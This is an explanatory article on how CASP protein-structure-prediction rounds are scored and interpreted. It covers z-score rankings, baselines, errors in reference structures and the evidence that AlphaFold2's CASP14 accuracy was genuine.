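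In CASP17's two-stage release, the organisers supplied MassiveFold's structures in the second stage, after the server deadline. Human groups' improvement between the stages therefore combines the effects of stoichiometry information, extra time and access to these structures. Servers had to submit without them, so their improvement is a cleaner measure of the effects of stoichiometry information and extra time.

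### A blind test that misled

CASP's tests of accuracy-estimation programs were blind, but they overstated how well the programs performed. CASP14 tested 70 methods on the structures that servers had submitted. The main measure was the loss, the GDT_TS of the best structure in the set minus that of the structure the program ranked first. The loss averaged about 10 points for the best programs.

The coronavirus experiment, in which these programs did badly, began shortly before CASP14. It used CASP_Commons, CASP's existing scheme for pooling predictions of proteins whose structures laboratories had not solved. According to conference slides by Kryshtafovych (2020), the organisers searched the new coronavirus's sequence in February 2020 for the proteins that were hardest to predict, chose ten, and started the experiment on 13 March. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues report in *Modeling SARS-CoV-2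 proteins in the CASP commons experiment* that 47 groups submitted over 3,000 predicted structures and 700 sets of accuracy estimates.

The estimates disagreed so much that one group had to devise a way to combine them to choose a structure for each protein. For ORF3a and ORF8, the two proteins whose structures laboratories later solved, AlphaFold2's predictions were much more accurate than the rest, with GDT_TS scores from 63 to 87, but the estimation programs had generally not ranked them highly.

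Many accuracy-estimation programs work by consensus, favouring the prediction most similar to the rest. The method assumes that correct predictions resemble one another while wrong ones are wrong in different ways. It works if many groups are roughly right, but it can fail when a few predictions are much better than the others. For example, a set of 45 predictions might include 40 from ordinary programs and five from a much better one. Suppose the ordinary predictions resemble one another with a GDT_TS of 60, while the better ones resemble one another at 90 but the ordinary ones at only 45. The average similarity to the other 44 predictions is then about 58 for each ordinary prediction and 49 for each better one, so a consensus program ranks an ordinary prediction first. If the better predictions score 87 against the real structure and the ordinary ones about 45, this choice loses 42 points.

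The same program seems to work well if the five better predictions are missing from the set, because the remaining 40 all score about 45 and the loss will be small whichever one it chooses. CASP14's test was of this kind. It used only server predictions, and DeepMind did not enter AlphaFold2 as a server, so no prediction was as far ahead of the rest as AlphaFold2's were in the coronavirus experiment.

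Some programs judge each structure separately, so consensus cannot explain their failures. Unusual properties of AlphaFold2's structures may have caused those failures instead. Two solved proteins are too few to estimate how often the programs fail. But the programs had disagreed about all ten proteins, which means many of the programs must have been wrong whatever the real structures looked like.

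CASP16 made the test harder by asking entrants to pick the best five from MassiveFold's thousands of structures (Fadini, 2025, *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16*). For single proteins, the organisers' overview counted only the 24 targets on which the quality of these structures varied widely. It measured accuracy with lDDT, which compares the distances between nearby atoms and runs from 0 to 1. The best independent programs had a median loss of about 0.05, compared with about 0.02 for AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates. CASP17 left single proteins out of the third-party tests again.

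This test avoids sets in which every structure is about equally good, but it could still miss the failure seen in 2020. MassiveFold's structures all come from AlphaFold-like programs, so a program could do well on them and still fail to recognise a good structure from a completely different method.

### How representative the targets are

A protein becomes a CASP target only if a laboratory wants its structure, determines it at the right time and is willing to keep it private for a while, and the organisers then accept it. Most rounds have about 50 to 100 targets, which are far from a random sample of the proteins in nature. Of the 103 structures that laboratories suggested for CASP16, 62 came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

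Laboratories can usually determine a protein's structure only if it holds a stable shape, so disordered proteins and regions, which lack one, are underrepresented among CASP targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that a lack of experimental data hinders research on disordered proteins in general. They therefore claim only that CASP14 solved the structure prediction problem for single, ordered proteins.

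The targets within a category may also be very similar. In CASP16, 189 of the 228 protein–ligand complexes involved one enzyme, autotaxin, so an average over all the complexes mainly shows how well a program handles autotaxin. The companies had also made most of the compounds while improving drugs for well-known proteins, so the PDB often contained similar chemical fragments. Only one target came from a search for new types of compound, and one group predicted it accurately.

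Results from a small number of targets are imprecise even if the targets are typical. If the eight antibody targets were a random sample, the best group's five successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 24 to 91 per cent. With 40 targets and a success rate of half, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

Despite these limits, groups that predict the same targets can be compared fairly on those targets, but a biologist deciding how far to trust a program on a particular protein should look at results for similar proteins, if there are enough of them. A benchmark built from recent PDB entries can be much larger, like the 2,600 complexes in Runs N' Poses, but developers can look up its answers. Pooling results from blind rounds over several years could cover more kinds of protein, but the programs would change in the meantime.

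## Scores, baselines and the limits of the reference structures

To rank groups that predicted the same targets, CASP has to combine dozens of scores into one number for each group. Assessors usually convert each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above the average for that target, and add up each group's z-scores. Adding up the raw scores would let a few hard targets dominate, since a group can lead by 40 points on a protein that most others get wrong but by only one or two on a protein that everyone gets right.

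### From scores to a ranking

Suppose five groups score 90, 60, 55, 50 and 45 on a target. The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 15.8, so the leader's z-score is 30 divided by 15.8, or 1.90. The other groups get 0, −0.3, −0.6 and −0.9. A perfect score of 100 would have raised the leader's z-score only to 1.93.

An outstanding score gains so little because it raises the standard deviation as well as the mean. If the leader is d points above the mean, the other N − 1 scores must lie a total of d points below the mean. The standard deviation is smallest, at d/√(N − 1), when those other scores are all equal. The leader's z-score therefore cannot exceed √(N − 1), which is 2 for five groups and about 10 for a hundred.

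The leader gets the highest z-score possible for a given number of groups whenever all the others tie. If four groups score 50, the fifth gets a z-score of 2 whether it scores 52 or 90. A ranking based on z-scores therefore shows which group led, but not how accurate its predictions were.

Very poor predictions cause a different problem by inflating the standard deviation. Suppose nine groups score between 76 and 84, one point apart, and a tenth scores 10 because its software failed. The standard deviation rises to 21, so the best group gets a z-score of only 0.5 and the ninth-best gets 0.1. In CASP16, Yuan and colleagues calculated z-scores twice to deal with this. They removed any prediction more than two standard deviations below the mean, then recalculated the mean and standard deviation from the rest. In the example, the best group now gets 1.5 and the ninth-best −1.5. The failed prediction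 would get −27, but the assessors raised any z-score below −2 to −2, and gave −2 to groups that skipped the target.

Assessors in other rounds have often set all negative z-scores to 0 instead, which can change who wins. If one group gets 0.4 on each of five targets and another gets 1.5 on three and −2 on two, the first group wins by 2.0 to 0.5 with a floor of −2 but loses by 2.0 to 4.5 with a floor of 0. A floor of 0 encourages groups to try risky methods, because a very bad prediction scores the same as an average one. Yuan and colleagues tried both floors and preferred −2, which separated the groups better. They argued that when most predictions are correct, it matters whether a group can produce a good structure every time.

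The ligand assessors, Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, ranked groups by average score instead of z-scores and counted each skipped target as zero (*Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, 2025). A group's average does not depend on who else entered, so the assessors could run another program later and compare it directly with the entrants.

For single proteins, the z-score for each target was a weighted sum of nine measures. GDT_HA (GDT_TS with the distance cutoffs halved), the accuracy of the group's own error estimates, and the structure's usefulness for molecular replacement each had a weight of one sixth. Yuan and colleagues found that removing any one measure left the top groups largely unchanged. The ranking changed a lot only when they gave more weight to MolProbity, which checks whether a structure is chemically plausible without comparing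 it with the reference.

Assessors test whether a group's lead could be due to the choice of targets by redrawing the targets at random 1,000 times and counting how often one group beats another. For single proteins in CASP16, three groups from the Yang lab were significantly ahead of the rest. For complexes, Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences among the top 20 groups in the main phase when they compared each group's preferred structure.

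### First choice and best of five

Each group submits five structures and names the one it considers best as its first choice. CASP ranks groups by the accuracy of their first choice and also by the most accurate of the five. A biologist with a new protein has no reference structure to compare five candidates with, so the first choice is closer to what a user would get. The best of five indicates whether a method can produce a good structure, and it rewards groups that cover several possibilities.

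The gap between first choices and the best of five predictions was large when CASP16 asked groups to predict how many copies of each chain a complex contains. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that the AlphaFold 3 server's first choice was correct for 14 of 41 targets, and that at least one of its five predictions was correct for 22. The gap was often smaller for the structures themselves. Across all groups, ligand predictions averaged 0.30 for first choices and 0.37 for the best of five, on a scale from 0 to 1.

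*Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*, a paper by a CASP16 entrant, compares the AlphaFold 3 server with the team's own installation of AlphaFold 3 on 12 single proteins. The server's first choices had an average GDT_TS of 83.0 and its best of five averaged 84.0, while the team's installation averaged 83.8 and 87.0. The first choices were almost level, but the team's installation had produced better structures that its confidence score did not rank first. With only 12 targets, one or two proteins could account for much of the difference.

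Most groups were poor at choosing among their own structures. For single proteins, many of the leading groups picked their best structure only slightly more often than the one time in five expected by chance. The group PEZYFoldings picked its best structure for 30 of 74 evaluation units and for 58 per cent of complexes. A wrong choice matters little if a group's five structures are nearly identical, so the success rate exaggerates the problem for some groups.

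The ranking also depends on whether groups are scored by their first choice or by the best of their five models. When Yuan and colleagues ranked groups on single proteins by first choice, the AlphaFold 3 server rose to second place, and its gap to the winner was not statistically significant. For complexes, the Kihara laboratory came first over all phases of CASP16 by best of five, but dropped when only first choices counted. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to wrong guesses about the number of chains.

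### Baselines

A score is easier to interpret when compared with that of a simple or standard method on the same target. The oldest baseline in CASP is the best available template, the known structure of a related molecule. A prediction no closer to the reference structure than the template adds nothing to what was already in the PDB. The CASP16 assessors applied this test to RNA predictions. But this baseline is of little use for a protein with no relative of known structure.

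The previous round's best methods provide another baseline. Public servers in CASP14 roughly matched the best methods of CASP13, so a new method that did no better would have offered biologists little.

Assessors can also compare entrants with a standard program, which they run themselves or somebody else enters. In CASP16, AlphaFold 3 was the most informative of these programs. All human groups could use its web server for proteins, so a group that did no better than AlphaFold 3 had gained nothing from its extra work. The table gives average scores, using first-choice models for proteins. LDDT-PLI, which runs from 0 to 1 like DockQ, measures how well the distances between the ligand's atoms and the surrounding protein match those in the reference structure.

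| Category | Measure | AlphaFold 3 | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | GDT_TS | 87.1 | about 85.5 for ColabFold and MassiveFold |
| Protein complexes | DockQ | 0.53 | 0.46 for ColabFold, with MassiveFold close to AlphaFold 3 |
| Protein–ligand complexes | LDDT-PLI | 0.80 | 0.69 for ClusPro, the best entrant |

Judging by ColabFold and MassiveFold, which both use AlphaFold2, AlphaFold 3 improved on its predecessor by less than two points for single proteins. Yet in CASP's default ranking of 110 groups, the AlphaFold 3 server came 13th, MassiveFold 40th and ColabFold 51st. When many groups have nearly the same accuracy, a small difference can move a program dozens of places. The order also depended on difficulty, and on the hardest single proteins ColabFold ranked 25th, ahead of the AlphaFold 3 server at 38th.

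AlphaFold 3's lead was much larger for ligands, but that result was not blind. During the season, its public server accepted only a short list of ligands. Elofsson's group worked around this by predicting with the most similar ligand on the list and then substituting the real one. It submitted these predictions in the wrong file format, and CASP did not officially score them. The 0.80 comes from a run by Gilson and colleagues after the season. They checked that AlphaFold 3 had been trained only on data available to the entrants, and ran it with almost no human input, which left little room to steer it towards the answers.

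AlphaFold 3 was scored as strictly as the entrants and got zero for any complex it could not handle. Among the four main proteins, it scored lower than ClusPro only on an enzyme from the COVID-19 virus, where it averaged 0.63 and ClusPro averaged 0.72. The zeros explain this result. AlphaFold 3 gave no result for the four ligands that bond chemically to that enzyme, and it averaged about 0.8 on the other 16.

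Boltz-1, a similar program, scored almost as high as AlphaFold 3 on two enzymes (0.87 against 0.88 and 0.84 against 0.87), but only 0.48 against 0.81 on autotaxin, which supplied most of the targets. AlphaFold 3 also correctly placed the ligand on WDR55, with an error of 0.48 Å, although the PDB held no similar complex for that protein. This was only one target, however, and the main proteins all had many known structures, which Gilson and colleagues suggest may have helped AlphaFold 3.

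A very simple baseline can show that a respectable score means little. In CASP16's test of binding strength, the best group's overall rank correlation with the measurements was 0.39. The assessors had first dropped 18 ligands whose values turned out to be public already, mostly in patents. Ranking the ligands by molecular weight alone did almost as well. Heavier molecules often bind more tightly because they touch more of the protein, but the rule is unreliable and had worked badly for one protein in an earlier blind challenge. Without the baseline, readers might have taken the 0.39 as evidence that the program had learned much about binding.

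### How accurate the reference structures are

Even a perfect method would not score 100 on every target, because the reference structures contain errors. In the rounds before CASP14, the best scores were higher for easier targets and levelled out at a GDT_TS of about 90 for the easiest. Kryshtafovych and colleagues took 90 as roughly the highest score to expect, so they counted predictions above it as competitive with experiment. A score of 90 corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.5 Å.

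The GDT_TS of about 90 at which older methods levelled off is only an indirect measure of experimental error. Those methods may have stopped there partly because of their own limitations, and the CASP14 trend starts above that level, at about 95 for the easiest targets. Comparing independent experimental structures of the same protein would be more direct, as the CASP16 assessors did for RNA. The threshold of 90 is a reasonable convention, but it does not show that a prediction scoring 91 is as good as an experiment and one scoring 89 is not.

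Experimental error seems to have lowered some CASP14 scores. The best predictions agreed less well with X-ray structures based on less detailed data, and even less well with structures from electron microscopy. But most of these targets had no known relatives, so the predictions may also have been worse, and the organisers could not separate the two effects. In at least one case the reference structure was clearly wrong, and a predicted structure helped researchers correct it. The experimenters had misaligned part of the sequence, and researchers used the prediction to identify which of two proline residues had an unusual bend.

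A reference structure can also be accurate and still differ from the protein's usual shape. In a crystal, each molecule presses against its neighbours, which can push loops out of place. Daniel Rigden, who assessed the refinement category, examined seven CASP14 targets whose best predictions were wrong in small regions. Of the 105 amino acids in those regions, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule. This suggests that the crystal had shaped many of them, although the evidence would be stronger with the same comparison for correctly predicted amino acids. Another target was one of 52 subunits of a bacterial flagellum, in which neighbouring chains swap parts of their folds. Entrants did not know how the subunits were assembled, so they predicted the chain on its own and scored poorly.

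NMR allows a better check, because researchers can compare both the prediction and the published structure with the original signals. Many of these signals come from pairs of hydrogen atoms that are usually within about 5 Å of each other. In *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a score that is 0 for a randomly coiled chain and 1 for the best possible fit to the signals. Accurate individual structures generally score above 0.6.

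| Target | AlphaFold2's best GDT_TS | Best fit of the experimental structure | Best fit of any predicted structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1055 | 90 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| T1027 | 67 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| T1029, as published | 47 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| T1029, revised | 90 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The published structure of T1029, a protein from a cyanobacterium, had passed the standard quality checks, yet more than half of the predicted structures fitted the signals better. The best fit came from a group other than AlphaFold2's. The experimenters had used only signals that they could assign to particular atoms with little ambiguity, and had left out many others. Huang and colleagues, who included two people from the original work, went back to the spectra and prepared a fuller list of signals. They then used AlphaFold2's predictions as a starting point for assigning the signals to atoms, and calculated a revised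 structure.

AlphaFold2's GDT_TS against the revised structure is 90, up from 47, but this is not an independent test, because AlphaFold2 had guided the revision. There are some signs that the revised structure is not just a copy of AlphaFold2's prediction. The researchers restarted the final calculation from a stretched-out chain, and the result fits the signals slightly better than AlphaFold2's predictions do. When they used the same procedure on a membrane protein with incomplete data, it did not reproduce AlphaFold2's complete structure. The strongest evidence against the published structure is still the original comparison, which did not depend on AlphaFold2.

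For T1027, an enzyme that produces light, the experimental structure was correct where it differed from the prediction. AlphaFold2 packed a helix from one end of the chain into the protein's core, where the experimental structure has a helix from the other end. The NMR signals fitted the experimental structure better. The protein is flexible, and a few signals match only AlphaFold2's version, so a small share of the molecules may take that shape. A low GDT_TS alone doesn't show whether the error is in the prediction or the reference structure. If assessors blamed the reference structure whenever a strong program scored badly, no result could count against the program.

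For binding strength, Gilson and colleagues calculated the ceiling. They assumed that a measurement is typically off by a factor of about three, added random errors of that size to the measured values 1,000 times, and compared each altered set with the original. The average rank correlation was 0.73, which is about the best a perfect method could expect. It was 0.76 for autotaxin but only 0.54 for chymase, another enzyme, because the chymase ligands covered a much narrower range of strengths, so small errors could change their order. The best group scored 0.39, well short of the ceiling, and most of the gap was due to the predictions.

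### Comparing one round with another

To compare rounds with different targets, the CASP organisers place each target on a difficulty scale based, like the CASP14 classes, on its resemblance to known structures. They plot the best GDT_TS for each target against its difficulty, fit a trend line for each round, and compare the lines at the same level of difficulty. Having more easy targets therefore does not by itself raise a round's line.

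The lines show the score of the best prediction from any group at each level of target difficulty. In the early rounds they fell steeply as targets got harder. In CASP13 the line stayed above 60 even for the hardest targets, and in CASP14 it fell only from about 95 to about 85. Even 85 is higher than the average that the mix of targets could have produced in earlier rounds. Nobody could have identified the best predictions in advance, so a typical user would have got less accurate predictions than the lines suggest.

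The scale leaves out some things that affect difficulty, including the number of related sequences whose structures are unknown. Programs learn from these sequences too, and databases of them have grown enormously, so some of the improvement between rounds may come from more data. More data alone was not enough, though, because the databases also grew during contact prediction's long plateau. For the hardest targets in CASP12 and CASP13, accuracy was still lower when a protein had few known relatives. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no such drop in CASP14, although AlphaFold2's developers found one in a larger test, for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

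Since CASP14, a target's resemblance to known structures has been a poor measure of its difficulty, so the assessors used ColabFold's scores instead when they compared single proteins in CASP15 and CASP16, as they did for complexes. The best group's average GDT_HA rose from 71.6 in CASP15 to 77.4 in CASP16, but ColabFold's rose more, from 64.7 to 72.2. The CASP16 targets were therefore probably easier, although updates to ColabFold may explain part of its gain.

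When Yuan and colleagues paired evaluation units of similar difficulty, the best predictions averaged 80.8 in CASP15 and 81.0 in CASP16, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.92). About a third of their random samples of CASP15 units with a similar mix of difficulty had better results than CASP16. The comparison covered 59 of the 74 CASP16 units, because ColabFold cannot predict proteins bound to DNA or RNA. It also used only the best prediction for each unit, so it could miss improvement among the other groups. More groups beat ColabFold in CASP16 than in CASP15, possibly because many of them now used AlphaFold 3.

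## Why the CASP14 result was believed

In CASP14, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of single protein chains to near experimental accuracy. The improvement was obvious, whereas assessors comparing CASP15 with CASP16 had to pair targets of similar difficulty to look for any improvement. The organisers announced the CASP14 result at the conference, more than seven months before DeepMind published its method.

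The case for believing the result has five premises: DeepMind could not have had the answers, it did not choose the questions or the scoring, its lead was not luck, the program, not the people running it, made the predictions, and the program also works on proteins outside CASP14. Some of these premises have stronger evidence than others.

### The claim in figures

*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over 92 domains. The best of AlphaFold2's five predictions scored above 70 for 87 domains and above 90 for 58. CASP considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment. In the assessors' ranking, AlphaFold2's z-scores added up to 244.0, an average of about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean per domain. The next best group, David Baker's, had a total of 90.8, an average of about 1.0. According to Kryshtafovych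 and colleagues, another group had a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold2 on only four targets.

Errors in ångströms are easier to picture. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 *Nature* paper that describes the method, Jumper, Evans and colleagues compared the groups on 87 of the domains. They fitted each prediction to the reference structure and measured the error over the best-fitting 95 per cent of the chain. The table gives the medians with their 95 per cent confidence intervals. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

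| Median error | AlphaFold2 | Next best group |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.96 Å (0.85 to 1.16) | 2.8 Å (2.7 to 4.0) |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å (1.2 to 1.6) | 3.5 Å (3.1 to 4.2) |

AlphaFold2 also did well on proteins with no detectable relative of known structure. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives its median GDT_TS for these as 87. The first AlphaFold reached 58.9 in CASP13, and the best median in CASP12 was about 40.

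### Could the answers have leaked?

The predictions were so good that they aroused suspicion. The organisers and assessors met online in August 2020, when the assessors knew the leading entrant only as group 427. Lupas and colleagues recall that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". CASP's embargoes and deadlines made large-scale leaks unlikely but could not rule out a private one.

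Andrei Lupas's group at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen proposed a check using Af1503, a microbial receptor whose X-ray data it had been unable to turn into a structure for almost a decade. Because no structure existed, none could have leaked. The protein became target T1100, and AlphaFold2, entered as group 427, scored about 80, while the next best groups scored about 55. Lupas's colleague Marcus Hartmann then used AlphaFold2's predictions to solve the crystal structure by molecular replacement.

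If leaked structures had explained group 427's other scores, the group should have done no better than its rivals on T1100. It did better, which is good evidence that its program was as accurate as the scores suggested. But a single target cannot prove that the structures of other targets did not leak. The structure of T1100 was also partly known, because NMR had already given the structures of some of its separate domains, though not accurately enough to solve the crystal structure.

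T1100 was not the only target of this kind. *Computational models in the service of X‐ray and cryo‐electron microscopy structure determination* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent AlphaFold2's predictions to the laboratories behind seven targets that had experimental data but no finished structure. The predictions helped solve four of them, and the data for the other three seem to have been too poor.

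The data AlphaFold2 used do not suggest a leak either. DeepMind trained it on PDB structures released by 30 April 2018, and it searched for templates in a copy of the PDB that DeepMind downloaded on 14 May 2020, around the start of the season.

### Can a crystal test the prediction that solved it?

The reference structure for T1100 was solved by molecular replacement starting from AlphaFold2's own prediction, which biases the score. The first phases in molecular replacement come from the starting structure, so the electron density map tends to show features of the prediction even where the protein lacks them. The reference structure is therefore probably somewhat closer to AlphaFold2's prediction, and further from everyone else's, than a structure solved independently would have been. But the crystallographers adjusted it to fit their measurements, and it ended up different enough from the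 prediction to give a score of about 80, so the bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 25 points.

One way to check for this problem is to see how well the placed prediction fits the measured strengths of the scattered X-rays, which the entrants never had. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* (McCoy, Sammito and Read, 2022) describes the score their software uses, the log-likelihood gain, which measures how much more probable the data are if the atoms are arranged as predicted than if the same atoms are scattered at random. A gain above 60 means that the position is probably right, whatever the symmetry of the crystal. For T1058, a bacterial membrane protein called FoxB, AlphaFold2's prediction reached 324. Henning Tidow's laboratory in Hamburg had tried more than 30 server predictions of FoxB, and none had worked even though many had the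 right overall fold, so a starting structure that is only roughly right can fail this test.

Another check is to use AlphaFold2's predictions to solve crystals whose structures are already known. McCoy and colleagues tried this with 34 crystals from CASP14. They succeeded with 31, partly succeeded with two and failed with one. They judged success by comparing the new maps with maps based on the final structures. Laboratories had solved nearly all of these structures without AlphaFold2, so in most cases the prediction had no influence on the standard of comparison.

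The three difficult cases show how to recognise a wrong prediction. One was T1030, a bundle of helices. Crystallographers set aside a small share of their measurements while they refine a structure, then calculate the finished structure's error in predicting them. In one domain of T1030, this error stayed above 50 per cent. Li, Fan and Ding (2024), in *Solving protein structures by combining structure prediction, molecular replacement and direct-methods-aided model*, count structures with errors of up to 30 per cent as acceptable.

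Li and colleagues also reduced the possible bias by leaving out most of the prediction. In 17 tests on CASP14 crystals they started from a single domain, so the software had to build the rest of the protein from the data. All 17 final structures were more than 97 per cent complete and had acceptable errors. When the researchers started from whole predictions, the phase error after molecular replacement was typically 48 to 79 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for random phases. The first five rounds of rebuilding reduced it by another 20 to 40 degrees.

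Independent measurements also supported the prediction of FoxB. The protein holds two haem groups, which contain iron, and the laboratory had located them with X-rays tuned to iron before it received the prediction. AlphaFold2's structure contained no haem, because the organisers had given entrants only the sequence, but the amino acids that bind the two haems were in the right places.

The cleanest comparison came from an RNA polymerase of AR9, a virus that infects bacteria. Electron microscopy gives a density map without using phases from a known or predicted structure, so AlphaFold2 had no influence on the map. Petr Leiman's group at the University of Texas had built about 90 per cent of the structure by hand when the organisers sent the predictions. These fitted the map almost everywhere, including regions without any known relative. One of the five protein chains had no similar sequence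 in GenBank, the main public archive of genetic sequences. "You would not believe how much effort we have put into getting this structure", Leiman wrote to the organisers, who showed the email in CASP's conference slides, *Excited experimentalists session* (2020).

T1100 is weaker evidence that AlphaFold2 was better than its rivals. Lupas and colleagues describe the other groups' predictions as poor starting points for molecular replacement, but McCoy and colleagues report that several of them could also be used to solve the crystal structure.

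### DeepMind did not set the test

Laboratories supplied the CASP14 targets, the organisers decided how to divide them, and the assessors chose the measures. GDT_TS had been in use since 1998, and the benchmark score of 90 came from the results of earlier rounds. DeepMind could not leave out a protein that AlphaFold2 got wrong. The targets were also hard. Bouatta and colleagues write that a new PDB structure picked at random would, on average, be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

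DeepMind chose the contest, though, and knew its scoring rules in advance. Bouatta and colleagues argue that protein structure prediction suits machine learning for some of the same reasons as the board game Go, where DeepMind had already succeeded. Both have a clear measure of success and plenty of data. A developer who trains for a known score may do well on that score without doing well on what it is meant to measure.

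But AlphaFold2 also led on other measures. GDT_TS uses only one atom per amino acid, but AlphaFold2's error over all atoms was less than half that of the next best group. In *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, 2021), the assessors extended the measures for high-accuracy predictions to all targets and also tested the predictions by molecular replacement. *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14* (Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf, 2021) examined the seven targets from electron microscopy separately. AlphaFold2 was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average on these too, both overall and on the hardest domains.

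Cragnolini and colleagues also compared the most accurate predictions directly with the density maps. They used a program to adjust each prediction to fit the map, much as a laboratory would when finishing a structure. For a protein from the duck hepatitis B virus, AlphaFold2's prediction had two helices about 2 Å out of place. After adjustment, the prediction fitted the map slightly better than the laboratory's structure did, scoring 0.83 against 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison supports AlphaFold2 without assuming that the laboratory's structure is correct.

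CASP scored domains separately, which hid some errors. In one chain of the AR9 polymerase, AlphaFold2 predicted both domains well, with scores of 84 and 79, but got the link between them wrong, so the domains pointed in the wrong directions.

DeepMind also chose which figures to quote, and its count of 58 domains above 90 uses the best of five predictions. Using the best of five made little difference, since the average GDT_TS was 88.0 for AlphaFold2's first-ranked predictions and 88.8 for the best of five. Both averages are lower than the median of 92.4 because a few predictions were much worse than the rest.

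### Could it have been luck?

A success on 58 of 92 domains is a rate of 63 per cent. If the domains were independent draws from a larger set of similar ones, the standard error would be

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 92) = 0.050

and the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 1.96 standard errors either side of 63 per cent, or about 53 to 73 per cent.

The true interval is wider, because the domains of one protein are not independent. Nine of the 92 domains came from a single RNA polymerase, a different one from AR9's. In AlphaFold2's submitted prediction of that polymerase, only two of the nine scored above 90. At the overall rate of 63 per cent, five or six would have. If all the domains in one experimental structure tended to succeed or fail together, the 92 results would give no more information than 52 independent ones, one for each structure. The interval for the share of similar domains scoring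 above 90 would then run from 50 to 76 per cent or wider.

AlphaFold2's lead over other groups is much more certain than how often it matches experiment. If it had been only as good as the best of all the other predictions for each structure, it would have had an even chance of winning each time, and the chance of it losing four or fewer out of 52 would be less than one in 10 billion. CASP14's ranking had 146 entries and one of them had to come first, but even multiplying by 146 to allow for this leaves a chance of about one in 100 million. This calculation assumes that the four targets on which another group did better came from four different structures. If they came from fewer, the chance is smaller.

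A lucky winner also tends to lead by a small margin. In *Target highlights in CASP14*, the best prediction for protein T1068 scored 96, and the next best group's scored 61. For T1074, the scores were 90 and 61. The gap was small for easy targets, such as a toxin-blocking bacterial protein whose two best predictions scored 98 and 96. DeepMind had also come first at CASP13 two years earlier, with a different program, but by a much smaller margin. Lupas and colleagues count the first AlphaFold's predictions as the best for only about a third of the CASP13 targets.

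### The program or the people

AlphaFold2 took part as a human group, so its scores may include the judgement of the people who ran it. DeepMind did intervene on some targets. The slides for its conference talk, *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), list the interventions and include the manual work on one protein among the things that went badly.

Each week, one researcher on a rota ran the program and checked its predictions in a standard set of plots. The checks covered the program's own estimate of how accurate each part of a prediction was, the distances it expected between amino acids, the differences among the five predictions, and physical faults such as clashing atoms. If the estimate was low, or the five predictions were suspiciously alike, the team tried to improve the result before the deadline. Most of this effort went to three targets.

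T1024 is a transporter, a protein that moves substances through a cell membrane by opening first to one side and then to the other. AlphaFold2's first five predictions were almost identical, so they covered only one of the two shapes. The PDB held related structures in both shapes, but the program did not use them when it had thousands of related sequences to work from. The team cut the list of sequences to 30, which made the program follow the templates, and submitted two of the original predictions with three of the new ones. The third of the five submissions, one of the new predictions, was closer to the experimental structure than any other group's submission and raised AlphaFold2's best score for the whole chain from 60.8 to 79.3.

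T1044, the polymerase with nine scored domains, is a chain of 2,180 amino acids. AlphaFold2 had trained on pieces of 256 amino acids, and parts of its prediction for the full chain collapsed. When the team predicted the domains separately, the program found too few related sequences for some of them. The team therefore searched for relatives of the whole chain, cut the results into domain-sized pieces, predicted a structure from each, and used those structures as templates for a prediction of the full chain. The average GDT_TS over the nine domains rose from 67.4 for the separate predictions to 85.4, and one domain rose from 16.6 to 83.3.

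T1064 was ORF8, a coronavirus protein with only 19 related sequences in the databases that AlphaFold2 normally searched. The team found five more, ran an experimental version of the program that produced more varied predictions, and ranked the results mainly by the program's confidence. The organisers report a GDT_TS of 87 for the best prediction.

Jumper and colleagues estimate in their account of CASP14 that these interventions added 1.14 points to the average GDT_TS of AlphaFold2's first choices. Without them, the average would have been about 87 instead of 88, a difference far too small to explain the lead.

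The team also changed the program during the season. After the trouble with T1044, it trained AlphaFold2 further on pieces of 384 amino acids and used the new version for later targets. When the team reran every target automatically with the final CASP14 version, the submitted predictions were only 0.01 points better on average than the reruns. The final version scored 86.5 on the domains of T1044 without any help.

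The rerun is weaker evidence than the blind predictions. DeepMind had improved the program in response to some of the same targets, although it was reacting to the program's low confidence and not to the answers. It also ran the comparison itself and did not share the predictions it had not submitted, so outsiders cannot recalculate the 1.14 or the 0.01.

Better evidence came once other people could run the program. In CASP16, ColabFold, an automatic program based on AlphaFold2, averaged about 85.5 on single proteins. The targets were different, so this average is not directly comparable to AlphaFold2's 88, but the predictions were blind and nobody at DeepMind made them. Li and colleagues used the public code to predict the whole T1044 chain, and the unmodified prediction gave a molecular replacement solution. This test was retrospective, and in such tests the program can find the released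 structure as a template unless the user excludes it.

### Proteins outside CASP14

Ninety-two domains are a small sample, so DeepMind also tested AlphaFold2 on PDB structures released after 30 April 2018, the cutoff for its training data. The team downloaded the PDB again in February 2021 and removed NMR structures, very short and very long chains, and all but one of each group of similar sequences, which left 10,795 chains. For the main test of accuracy, it also removed any chain in which even a small part had a sequence more than 40 per cent identical to that of an older structure. On the remaining 3,144 chains, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å (confidence interval 1.40 to 1.56 Å).

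This error of 1.46 Å is larger than the 0.96 Å in CASP14, partly because the test scored whole chains, so a wrong angle between two domains counted against the program. But it is still about half the error of the next best group in CASP14, whose predictions the assessors scored domain by domain.

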